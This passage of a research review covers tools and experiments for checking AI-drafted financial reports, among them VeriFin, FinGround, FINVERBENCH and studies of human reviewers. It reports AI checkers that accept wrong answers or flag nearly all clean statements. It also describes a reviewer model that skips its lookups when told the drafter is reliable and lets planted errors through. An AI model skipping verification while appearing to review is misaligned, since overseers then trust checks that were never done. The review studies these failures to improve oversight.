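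A spreadsheet formula could do almost everything Z3 does here, and VeriFin's strictness comes from how it chooses the inputs and the formula. Other lines in Apple's income statement allow a second check of the same kind, because gross profit of $195,201 million minus operating income of $133,050 million also equals $62,151 million.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin in 18 settings, pairing each of six models with each of three question sets. They wrote one set, XBRLFiling, from calculations in the annual filings of 28 US companies, and selected questions for the other two from existing benchmarks, TAT-DQA and FinanceBench. VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any setting. The results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models, show how many correct answers VeriFin failed to accept. The last row is for a language-model judge, which reads the question, evidence and answer and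 decides whether to accept the answer.

| GPT-5.5's answers | XBRLFiling | TAT-DQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600 | 403 | 67 |
| Correct answers accepted | 560 | 282 | 34 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers rejected | 37 | 28 | 6 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Coverage (share of questions decided) | 100% | 80.1% | 70.1% |
| Accepted answers that are correct, 95% interval | 99.3–100% | 98.7–100% | 89.7–100% |
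| Wrong answers accepted by the judge | 1 | 31 | 9 |

The judge's published scores imply that it accepted 402 of the 403 answers on TAT-DQA, including all 31 wrong ones. For Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones on XBRLFiling, while the judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones.

Some of VeriFin's zero-error results are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.5 gave only three wrong answers on XBRLFiling, so VeriFin had few errors to catch. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, gave hundreds, and VeriFin rejected 460 of them and accepted none. Two of the FinanceBench results are based on only ten accepted answers each, so the confidence interval for the share that are correct starts at 69.2%. Even the best interval, 99.3% to 100%, allows for about one wrong answer in 140 accepted, far more than the target of one in 5,000 for a 50-claim report.

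Abstentions and false alarms create work for reviewers. Across the 18 settings, coverage ranged from 49.3% to 100%, and VeriFin rejected between 6 and 73 correct answers. If a 50-claim memo went the way of GPT-5.5's answers on FinanceBench, a reviewer would have about 15 abstentions to resolve, plus four or five correct claims that VeriFin had rejected. (The paper gives two figures for how often VeriFin's decisions in that setting were right, 86.7% and 89.4%.)

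The causes of these failures resemble the drafting errors that VeriFin is supposed to catch. It checked one correct answer for fiscal 2025 against facts from fiscal 2026. In another case, it treated the net value of property and equipment as the gross value and subtracted depreciation a second time. It sometimes abstained even though the necessary figures were in the filing, because it could not connect them to the concepts in the question.

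The tests also suited VeriFin's design. Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the same declared calculations that VeriFin uses as a source of formulas. Of the 59 measures in VeriFin's registry, 19 are specific to FinanceBench. They also kept only the TAT-DQA questions they could match to XBRL data. These choices make sense for testing the method where it applies, but coverage would probably be lower on unselected questions.

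VeriFin can also return a rejected answer to the model with an explanation of the conflict. On XBRLFiling, Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of its rejected answers after one such explanation, and 6.5% after a plain request to try again. The two figures come from different sets of answers, so they aren't a controlled comparison. The explanation can also include the filed values and the formula, but that leaves the model little to work out, so software that has both might as well insert the figure itself.

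### Internal data and wrong tags

VeriFin checks a single number given as the answer to a question, but a draft consists of sentences. To check "Operating profit rose 3.5%", a company would first need software to turn the sentence into a question about the change in profit and the answer +3.5%. VeriFin could then reject that answer because the change was −3.5%. It could not check a sentence about why profit fell, because that sentence has no number to check.

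A company's internal data, such as monthly sales by region, often have no XBRL tags, because companies tag the accounts they file. A finance department can instead use a fact ledger and add the accounting basis to each entry. Its accounting system could supply many of the formulas, because it already records which accounts add up to which totals. Luo and colleagues' checker didn't use tags, which lets it cover more kinds of document but probably contributed to its mix-ups of quarterly and annual figures.

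Filed tags can also be wrong. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *AUDITFLOW*, collected 1,000 recorded violations of data-quality rules from 548 quarterly and annual filings by 319 companies. The violations involved wrong signs, breakdowns that didn't add up, and totals that didn't match their parts. The study doesn't show how common such errors are, because its sample contained only known violations.

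Most of the accuracy in analysing these errors came from fixed rules. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both the value in the filing and the value that the rules implied. The rules alone produced correct answers in 86.7% of cases. Adding three AI agents raised this to 87.7% when the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but three of the six models made the results worse. When Wang and colleagues removed the rules in a smaller test of 300 cases, Sonnet's score fell from 88.7% to 62.0%.

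The value a rule implies may not be the true one. In the researchers' illustration, a filing reports total assets of 100, but its current assets of 60 and other assets of 45 add up to 105. The total may be wrong, or one of the parts may be, and someone has to check the company's records to find out which.

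## Checking sentences, and using language models as checkers

To check a claim that profit fell because of freight costs, someone has to read the sources and decide whether they support it, since comparing figures with tables isn't enough. This is slow work. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* reports that experts estimate it takes about four hours to review just the tables in a company's annual report. Checking a whole 10-K can take a large team weeks. Language models read much faster and find many errors in tests, but they also flag a lot of correct text, and some flag nearly everything.

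### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose the draft about the invented wholesaler contains this sentence: "Revenue rose about 9% and outpaced costs, reflecting strong demand." A prose checker typically handles it in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into claims that can each be true or false separately.
2. Sort the claims by type, because a growth rate needs a different check from an explanation.
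3. Retrieve the table rows or passages that bear on each claim.
4. Decide whether this evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. Repair or delete the claims that fail.

| Claim | Type | Evidence in the bundle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose about 9% | Figure, hedged | Revenue rose 8.5% | Supported, if "about" allows for rounding |
| Revenue grew faster than costs | Comparison | Revenue rose 8.5%; costs, by calculation, rose 10.4% | Contradicted |
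| Strong demand caused the rise | Cause | None | Unsupported |

A mistake at any step affects the later ones. If the software splits a sentence from its heading and loses the words "fourth quarter", it may compare a quarterly figure with an annual one. If it fails to retrieve the right passage, a true claim will look unsupported.

### Comparisons, causes, hedges and omissions

A comparison depends on at least two facts, and one of them may not be in the table. The wholesaler's table has no row for costs, so the checker has to subtract profit from revenue in both years before it can judge whether "outpaced" is accurate.

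A sentence can also be wrong when its number is right. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 wrong answers that AI agents gave to questions about company finances. One agent reported that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years, and called this the majority. Another, asked about Citibank's pension expense, correctly calculated that −27 + 21 = −6, but then reported an increase of $6 million.

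Errors in pure arithmetic were rare. Guan and colleagues attributed 145 of the 190 wrong answers to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and only two to arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. (A language model did the sorting and nobody checked it, so the exact split is uncertain.)

Causal claims are harder still to check, because sources can confirm each fact in a sentence without confirming that one caused the other. A filing might report that freight costs rose and that profit fell without connecting them. A checker that retrieves passages on the same topic will find both facts and may pass "profit fell because of freight costs". To verify that claim, the checker would need a passage in which the company gives that reason, and even this only shows what management believes. A source that attributes the fall "in part" to freight also doesn't support a draft that attributes it "mainly"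 to freight.

Hedges like "about" have no fixed margin of error. Most readers would accept "about 9%" for 8.5%, and some would accept "about 10%". Hedges about the future can be missed altogether. Software that scores similarity of meaning can easily treat "higher tariffs may reduce margins" and "higher tariffs will reduce margins" as support for each other, because they differ by only one word.

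To find omissions, a checker needs a list of required facts to search for in the draft. Guan and colleagues' system checks agents' answers this way, rejecting any that lack a fact the question requires. It can derive the list from the question, but a report doesn't come with one, so a person has to supply the list, for instance as required entries in a fact ledger.

### FinGround

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that carries out all five steps on AI-written answers about company filings. The system sorts claims into six types. F1, in the last column, measures how well it detects wrong claims.

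| Type | Example | How FinGround checks it | Share of test claims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Total revenue was $42.3 billion" | Exact match with a table cell | 31.2% | 88.1% |
| Temporal | "Revenue declined in Q3 2024" | Extracts the period and compares it | 18.7% | 92.3% |
| Comparative | "Revenue grew 15% year-over-year" | Redoes the calculation | 16.8% | 89.7% |
| Entity-attribute | "The CFO is Jane Smith" | Matches the name with the role | 14.3% | 95.6% |
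| Computational | "Gross margin was 62.4%" | Reconstructs the formula | 13.8% | 90.2% |
| Regulatory | "Per SEC Rule 10b-5 requirements" | Looks up the rule | 5.2% | 91.8% |

None of the six types covers claims about causes. Guo and colleagues report that 97.3% of their test claims fit exactly one type, but those claims came from answers to questions about filings. Management commentary would probably fit less well, because it exists largely to explain results.

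To check a computational claim, FinGround picks the implied formula from a library of 47, fetches the inputs from table cells and recalculates the result, allowing a difference of 0.5%. In a separate test on 200 computational claims, FinGround found all of the errors, compared with 57% for a general-purpose checker. The difference can't all be due to recalculation, because the two systems also split claims and matched evidence differently.

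The main test used 1,200 questions with answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Financial experts had labelled the 4,847 claims in those answers. FinGround's detector is a small model trained on GPT-4o's judgements, so it costs only about $0.003 per question to run.

Detection scores combine two measures. Recall is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. FinGround's recall was 90.2% and its precision 92.7%. If a draft had 100 wrong claims, it would flag about 90 of them, along with about seven correct claims. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low:

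F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.927 × 0.902 / (0.927 + 0.902) = 91.4%

Recall fell to 71.4% when the wrong figure was within 5% of the true one. Confusing Home Depot's operating margin of 13.0% with its adjusted margin of 13.4% would be an error of this size. Most of the errors the system missed were percentages off by 0.3 points or less and amounts of money off by up to 2%. With only 50 claims in this test, the true recall could be from about 58% to 82%, a wider range than the paper gives. Guo and colleagues advise people to check every numerical claim by hand when small errors matter. It would take less work to have software compare the figures exactly with the tables and to use the model for the rest.

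Hedged language caused 52% of FinGround's false alarms. Another 31% involved restated figures, for which the filings contain both the original and corrected values.

The models that wrote the test answers are old, and so are the two others the researchers tried, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They made many mistakes. Even in the most reliable category, regulatory claims, 8.3% were wrong or unsupported, as were 28.4% of computational claims. Newer models make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to spot.

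Guo and colleagues also ran a four-week pilot in which 24 analysts at one financial firm put 1,847 questions to the system. Twenty of the analysts rated it at least four out of five. The analysts strongly preferred citations that named a table's row and column to ones that named a paragraph, and valued explanations that set the two conflicting figures side by side. The pilot had no control group, so it can't show whether the tool saved time or prevented errors. Its count of 27 missed errors includes only those that an analyst noticed.

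### Repairing or deleting a failed claim

FinGround rewrites each failed claim using the retrieved evidence and adds a citation. In a sample of 300 rewritten claims, 93.2% were faithful to the sources and 4.1% contained a new error. In one case, the draft said operating margin had improved by 3.2 percentage points. FinGround changed this to 1.2, but the figures in the filing work out to 1.1.

These errors become more common when an answer needs several repairs. The share of answers with a new error was 4.1% after one repair, 7.9% after two and 14.3% after three or more. FinGround therefore rewrites the whole answer when at least three claims fail. This seems to reduce the share to 8.6%, although the sample was too small to be sure.

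Sorting claims by type seems to help with repair as well as detection. When the FinGround researchers applied an earlier general-purpose method that treats all claims alike, 34% of its repairs to computational claims introduced new errors. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) also have the user define a list of error types before a model detects and edits errors in financial answers. Repair was also difficult in *AuditBench*, where models struggled to explain the errors they had found in financial statements and to correct them.

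Repairing a draft can also make it more faithful without making it much more useful. On one set of questions, 18.6% of claims were contradicted or unsupported with GPT-4o alone, compared with 3.6% with the full FinGround system. The share of questions answered correctly rose only from 73.4% to 75.1%.

Deleting a failed claim can't introduce a wrong figure, but it can create an omission. If the checker deletes the false claim that the wholesaler's operating profit rose 3.5%, the reader never learns that profit fell. The draft then passes the check, although it is more misleading than before.

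It seems safest to match the remedy to the claim, with software correcting figures from the ledger and a person handling unsupported claims about causes. When two figures conflict, FinGround chooses the one from the most recent filing. That would be wrong for a report on an earlier quarter, whose source bundle contains only the original figure. Every repaired sentence needs to be checked again.

### Models that flag everything

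FinGround was trained for its task, but many companies will ask a general-purpose model whether a document contains errors. Panda's *FINVERBENCH* shows how poorly this can work.

Panda tested fixed rules on companies' accounts, and also tested language models using a prompt that listed common checks. The models were given 43 clean sets of statements and 62 with one wrong figure each, usually off by 0.5% to 20%. Fourteen runs were complete, each with a different model.

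| Model | Faulty sets flagged (recall) | Clean sets flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 75.2% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 74.3% |

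Nine of the fourteen runs flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. The table also shows that F1 can't be the only measure. A model that flags everything gets an F1 of 74.3%, well above Gemma's 60.8%, but Gemma is the more useful checker because its flags help somewhat in telling wrong statements from clean ones.

The models' arithmetic was mostly correct. Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 described real differences between the visible figures. In most cases, the simplified statements had left out the items that explained the differences, as with Cisco's current assets, so redoing the arithmetic would only have confirmed the differences. Panda also wrote a prompt warning that lines may be missing, but hasn't tested it across models. Treating such differences as errors would also cause false alarms when checking drafts, since every summary leaves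 things out.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was partly due to an unintended formatting clue. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. When Panda rounded the planted figures to match the rest, the model missed 13 of the 62 errors, and its recall fell from 100% to 79.0%. It still raised no false alarms. Those are good results for a first screening, but a company couldn't rely on the model's check alone.

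Current models are also only partly competent at detecting inconsistencies within a single table, according to *SEC-FinTables* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its 103,395 tables include both real ones and ones with planted errors, such as a total that doesn't match its parts.

Language models that check prose show a similar pattern of high recall and many false alarms. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* planted 4,123 errors in 973 documents, most of them Chinese. GPT-4o, the best model tested, got an overall F1 of 48.3%, against 63.6% for people. GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that required reasoning across a document, such as growth given as 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in a table, while people found 44%. But only 28% of GPT-4o's flags were right, compared with 85% of people's. F1 also fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 words to about 50,000. GPT-4o is an old model,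 and it had an advantage in this test because it had generated the errors.

A model can also be too lenient. Guan and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge 357 long answers by AI agents, and it accepted 120 of the 190 wrong ones while rejecting only 12 correct ones. When the same model judged single figures from company filings, it rejected about half of the correct answers (247). On each of two other sets of questions about financial tables and text, it rejected more than 330 correct answers. The judge had less evidence than Guan and colleagues' own system, which might explain some of the rejections. Still, a company can't assume that a model strict with one kind of document will be strict with another.

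### How much a model chooses to check

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, studied a different weakness, which is that a model may not look at the sources at all. The paper starts from a theory of checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find. Early minutes are therefore worth more than later ones. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, R the minutes needed to repair one, and c the minutes it costs if it gets through. Checking pays only when q is above a threshold, q† = κ / (c − R), and the best checking time is then κ × ln(q / q†).

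With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 0.85%. The best checking time is about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than a minute if 1% do. Errors get through in about 0.85% of drafts in both cases, so a more accurate drafter shortens checking but doesn't reduce errors in the released reports until checking is no longer worthwhile. The theory also predicts that a reviewer who overestimates the drafter's accuracy will finish sooner and miss more errors.

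Lijo tested this with briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. The figures came from 10-Q filings made after the models' training data was collected. Each draft contained at most one planted error, such as a year-to-date figure, another company's figure or transposed digits. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time. According to its prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error lost 10 hours. Nine lookups took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were wrong. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before the main run of 540 sessions.

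| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The first lookups find more errors than later ones | Broadly supported. With 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups, the reviewer caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of errors |
| Checking increases with the stated error rate | Supported on average |
| Checking increases gradually | Not supported. In 96% of 120 reviews, the model made no lookups or all nine |
| A reviewer who overrates the drafter checks less | Supported. The model made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft |
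| It also lets more errors through | Supported. Errors got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none |

When Lijo stated an error rate of 2%, the model checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At stated rates of 10% and above, it always checked everything. It evidently compared the cost of a full check with the expected cost of an error, as the prompt encouraged, and ignored the option of a partial check.

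For the last two hypotheses, Lijo used 40 drafts, 12 of which contained an error, and told the model that the drafter's error rate was 3%. The model made no lookups in 29 of the reviews and missed nine of the 12 errors. When given the true rate of 30%, it caught all 12. Adding an instruction to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

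In these tests, the model failed to correct errors only when it hadn't looked up the source line. The software that runs the checker could therefore count lookups and reject any verdict on a figure until the model has opened its source line. It could also withhold the drafter's track record from the model.

The experiment isn't evidence about human reviewers, because its reviewer was one model that had the costs written into its prompt and couldn't become bored or tired. A person with the filing open would also see more than one line at a time. The errors were artificial. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model that wrote the drafts, made none of its own in 140 briefs, so Lijo couldn't test whether the reviewer would catch errors that models make naturally. Using Haiku to draft and Sonnet to review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and no errors were released either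 way.

### When a model checker saves work

A checker's precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 memos contain 5,000 claims, of which 60 (1.2%) are contradicted, roughly the rate in the memo study. If the checker catches 90% of the contradicted claims and wrongly flags 6.1% of the correct ones, the false-alarm rate that Guo and colleagues observed in their pilot, it would flag 54 contradicted claims and about 300 correct ones. Then 15% of its flags would be right, compared with 92.7% in FinGround's main test, where errors were much more common.

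This checker could still be worth using. A reviewer would have to examine about 355 claims instead of 5,000, and resolving each one correctly would leave only six errors. At most six memos in 100 would then be faulty, compared with about 40 before checking, although this still falls short of one in 100. If all the wrong figures were close to the true ones and recall was 71%, about 17 errors would remain.

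Automatic repair would undo part of the gain from checking. If 4.1% of repairs introduced an error, rewriting all 355 flagged claims, most of which were already correct, would add about 15 errors to the six that the checker had missed.

A checker is not useful if it flags correct text almost as often as wrong text. In Panda's test, GPT-4.1 flagged 100% of the faulty statements and 95.3% of the clean ones, so a flag barely changes the odds that something is wrong. Reviewers would still have to check almost everything, and they might start to ignore the flags.

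A company can easily test a checker for false alarms by running it on reports that people have already verified. If it flags most of them, the company needs a different prompt or model. The company can then plant errors to see which ones the checker misses, provided that their format matches the rest of the text. The checker is most useful when it has to name the claim, the source line and the conflict, because a reviewer can settle such a flag in seconds, whereas a general warning such as "This document contains errors" leaves the reviewer to find them.

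### Checkers from the drafter's own family

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, together they miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same errors. A model that checks a draft by another model from the same company may likewise miss the draft's errors, because similar training may have given the two models similar weaknesses.

None of these studies properly tests whether a checker misses errors for reasons it shares with the drafter. In *FinVerify*, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and judged the answers in four of the five test sets, and Guan and colleagues didn't try a judge from another company. The model wasn't lenient with its own work, since it rejected hundreds of its own correct answers, but that doesn't show which errors it missed because of shared weaknesses. In Lijo's experiment, the drafter and reviewer were both Claude models, but the errors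 were planted, not made by the drafter. FinGround's detector, trained on GPT-4o's judgements, got an F1 of 91.4% on text by GPT-4o and about 88% on text by Llama and Claude models, probably because it had learned from text similar to GPT-4o's.

Panda's results suggest that the company behind a model is a poor guide to how the model behaves as a checker. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6 behaved in opposite ways on clean statements, while seven models from four companies gave identical verdicts on all 105 sets. Those verdicts were false alarms, so they aren't evidence about whether the models miss the same errors, but they show that using a second model from another supplier doesn't guarantee an independent check.

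A direct test would collect drafts with natural errors from two model families, have a model from each family check all of them, and compare the errors each one misses. Until someone does this, it is safer to assume that two models will miss some of the same errors. For figures, a company can use a more independent kind of check, such as the comparison with filed XBRL data that Hall and colleagues use. There is no equivalent check for causes and hedged wording, so a second model may add little there, and a person who knows the business still needs to check the most important claims.

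## What human reviewers catch and miss

People miss many errors when they check figures, even with the source table in front of them. In the largest of the experiments described below, they caught about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that didn't fit a definition shown on the same screen. The reviewers weren't accountants, who would probably do better.

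### Four kinds of checking

A thorough reviewer does four different jobs, and the Home Depot memo contains an error for each of them to find.

| Job | How the reviewer does it | What it would find in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Find each figure in the sources, with the same period, measure and unit | The operating cash flow of $19.8 billion covers the year, not the quarter |
| Recompute | Redo growth rates, margins and totals | Three product groups add up to $153.2 billion in a quarter with sales of $39.7 billion |
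| Read for sense | Ask whether the statements fit each other and the business | The memo reports a fall in decor sales, then says that nothing on its list declined |
| Look for gaps | List what readers need from the sources, then look for it in the draft | The extra week, without which earnings per share fell |

Software can do much of the tracing and recomputing, but it helps less with the other two jobs. Reading for sense depends on knowing roughly how large the company's figures should be. Someone who knew that Home Depot sells about $160 billion of goods a year would question a figure of $52.8 billion for building materials in one quarter without looking anything up.

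### Why a fluent draft is hard to check

Luo and colleagues found contradictions in only about one claim in 73, so a reviewer who traces every claim will find that nearly all are right. After a few memos without errors, a reviewer would naturally expect the next one to have none either.

The text of a model's draft doesn't show where the errors are. An analyst who is unsure of a figure may leave a gap, a question mark or an awkward sentence, but a model can write a wrong figure as smoothly as a right one. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) similarly argues that polished output is easier to accept without reconstructing the logic behind it.

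People also tend to rely too much on automated output, which is called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is mainly about language models that check software, summarises the research on people and distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as accepting a draft's incorrect statement that profit rose. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

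Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants used a model for a task that looked ordinary but that the model did badly. They finished faster than colleagues without the model but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Over-reliance could explain the errors, but so could low stakes, because people have less reason to check their work when a mistake would barely affect them.

The cost of too much trust can be large compared with the time it saves. In Lijo's theoretical example, where a missed error takes ten hours to put right, suppose a reviewer believes that drafts are wrong a tenth as often as they really are. That reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft but adds about 34 minutes to the total work, once the extra missed errors are included. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake, and expects ten times too many errors, wastes only about seven minutes. (The first result assumes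 that more than 8.5% of drafts contain an error, which was easily true of the memos.)

### Detection rates in three experiments

Each of these three experiments covers part of the reviewer's job, but none gave experienced accountants a complete AI-drafted report with a known set of errors, which is the test a finance department would most want.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 US crowd workers check whether greenhouse gas figures matched tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, one at a time, with a sentence giving a company's emissions "according to the AI" for a certain year and scope (a category of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity). The researchers had written the sentences themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models had made in earlier work. The task is much like checking financial results, since both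 require finding the right row and column.

The human scores in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* came from two second-year finance students. They read 100 documents, mostly or entirely Chinese, in which a model had planted errors. Documents in the full collection contained about four errors each. People had presumably written the original text, so the study tested proofreading rather than the checking of AI drafts.

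*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested three people who had worked in lending. Each received between 42 and 47 bank statements, payslips and tax forms for one invented loan applicant. AI agents had altered the names, addresses and identifying numbers in real documents but left the amounts unchanged. As a result, many files contained mismatches, such as two different account numbers on one statement. The reviewers' instructions mentioned authenticity, but nobody told them that the files were forged.

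| Reviewers | Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (Beck and colleagues) | Wrong digits | 82% |
| | Figure from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| | Figure that breaks a definition | 31% |
| Finance students (*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*) | Simple slips, such as an impossible date | 61% |
| | Wrong terms, units or legal references | 45% |
| | Contradictions and wrong calculations | 44% |
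| Loan reviewers (Ren and colleagues) | Mismatch within one file | 39% |
| | Mismatch visible only across files | 6% |

In each experiment, people caught fewer errors when finding them required more knowledge or a comparison with information further away. This is a problem for financial reports, where the worst errors are often of that kind. A reviewer can see a wrong digit by looking at one cell, but has to know the difference between operating and free cash flow to notice that a draft has confused them.

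Reviewers also raise false alarms when they lack relevant knowledge. One of the crowd workers' tables, from BlackBerry, came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of measuring emissions from electricity. Only 21% of people judged it correctly.

The loan reviewers' results are the weakest evidence, because the sample was tiny, every file was a forgery, and the study has ties to a vendor, Scam.ai. The reviewers also had little time, since the advertisement suggested one to three hours for the whole package, or at most about four minutes per file. Their reasons are still interesting. In seven cases they thought a savings statement looked cropped or edited, but the genuine statements had the same shading and layout. Of the 132 judgements, 14 raised well-founded concerns, all of which came from comparing identifying numbers. Reviewers of AI drafts have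 the same problem, because they can tell little about whether a text is correct from how it looks.

The crowd workers had an advantage over reviewers of reports because they were asked on every screen whether the figure was correct, and among the seven tables used for scoring, four of the figures were wrong. Someone reading a memo has to decide which sentences to doubt, and few of them will be wrong. Reviewers may well catch a smaller share of such rare errors.

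Claude's memos averaged about 0.64 contradicted claims each. Even a reviewer who caught 77% of those would leave about 0.15 per memo, so up to 15 memos in 100 would still contain an error. Reducing that to one in 100 would require catching roughly 98%.

Inspections of working spreadsheets and audits of real accounts can't by themselves give a comparable detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the inspectors missed. They do show how often inspectors raise concerns that turn out to be harmless. Only 31% of the issues that Powell and colleagues raised about working spreadsheets were errors. About 85% of the finance students' flags were correct, but the errors they were looking for were artificial and presumably easier to recognise once found.

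### Accountants and uncertain entries

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed detailed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI accounting software (Murray, 2025, *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*). The software did tasks such as categorising transactions, and gave confidence scores for its suggestions.

Senior accountants intervened when the software's confidence score dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output, even when the software flagged it as uncertain. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* adds that accountants overall still tended to follow the software's suggestions for uncertain transactions. Choi and Xie think experienced staff may be better at interpreting the confidence scores.

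The study covers bookkeeping entries, not report prose. Each entry has a category that an accountant can accept or change, and the software in the study also gave it a score. A sentence about why profit fell usually has neither, so a senior reviewer can't react to a falling score.

The firms that used AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed. The researchers count the extra detail as better reporting quality, but it doesn't show that the entries were correct. The firms had also chosen to use the software, so they may already have differed from other firms.

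Choi and Xie planned an experiment to avoid that problem. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), they wanted to recruit about 300 accountants, have 50 do tasks with AI and 50 without, and record errors among other things. The entry, last updated in April 2025, lists the experiment as still in development and gives no results. The experiment could provide better evidence on what accountants miss, though again for tasks like classifying transactions and reconciling accounts.

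A survey by Macabacus, which makes software for building financial models and presentations, also found a gap between junior and senior staff. In the survey, 43% of analysts and associates said AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors (Randall, 2026, *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*). Junior staff often produce the drafts, so a company that has them check their own AI output may be relying on its least sceptical reviewers.

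### Errors that got out, and time spent checking

Several surveys from 2026 asked finance staff what had got past review and how much they checked. All involve businesses with a commercial interest in finance software. Workiva, which sells a reporting platform, announced its results in *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026). FSN's *AI in Finance* (2026) comes from a publisher for finance executives and features the vendor insightsoftware. Capterra, a software review site, surveyed accountants, and the Earmark Podcast discussed the results.

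| Survey | Who answered | Errors that got out | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workiva | 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability staff, including 847 top executives | 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached outsiders or the board | No figure |
| Macabacus, reported by Randall | Its own users; number not stated | 62% believed an AI error had reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past year | 85% spent at least 30 minutes checking before content went to a client |
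| FSN | 311 senior finance staff | No figure | 85% always or often checked AI output |
| Capterra, discussed on the Earmark Podcast | Accountants; number not stated | No figure | Nearly half checked every output; a third caught errors at least half the time |

These answers don't measure how often reports contain errors. Workiva's 26% is the share of executives who answered yes, and a single error in thousands of documents would be enough for a yes. The figure also excludes any errors that internal auditors missed. In the Macabacus survey, 46% of those who believed that an error had escaped answered "probably, but no one noticed", so only about a third of all respondents had more than a suspicion.

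Survey answers about trust in AI can vary greatly with the wording of the question. Workiva found that 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output without human review. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) splits this into 45% very confident and 39% somewhat confident. Only 5% of the finance leaders in Bacudo's report would trust AI with an unreviewed board report. Both results could be true, because executives can feel somewhat confident in a tool and still not want to send its work to the board unread.

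FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 89% of the investors in Workiva's survey were concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated information in company disclosures, and 47% looked for errors. Investors may therefore soon find a mistake that the company's own reviewer missed.

The time people report spending on checks looks short for a thorough review. Beck and colleagues' crowd workers took about 48 seconds per figure once they were used to the task, with the right table already on the screen. At that pace, checking 50 claims would take 40 minutes, plus the time to find each table in hundreds of pages. If one claim in 73 is wrong, a reviewer who missed no errors would spend about an hour on checks for each one found.

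Checking uses up some of the time that AI drafting saves. In the FSN survey, 58% of respondents saved between one and five hours a week by using AI, and 16% saved nothing. Nearly 20% said they frequently had extra work because they had to check its output, and another 63% said they sometimes did. Bacudo's figure of 26% of the working day spent on checking suggests a heavier burden.

### What helps a reviewer

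Links from figures to table cells save time, but there is only weak evidence that they help reviewers find more errors. In Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' experiment, links made readers faster but no better at finding planted errors. This may be because readers still have to check the row label and column heading after a link takes them to the cell. The crowd workers already had the table in view and still accepted about 23% of the figures from the wrong year or scope. Showing the period, measure and unit next to the linked figure might make such errors easier to notice.

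In theory, easier checking should also reduce errors. In Lijo's example, if 10% of drafts are faulty, halving the average time needed to find an error would shorten the best checking time from about 12 minutes to eight and halve the share of faulty drafts released, from 0.85% to 0.42%. This assumes that reviewers use some of the time saved to search more thoroughly, but the people with links seem to have used all of it to finish faster.

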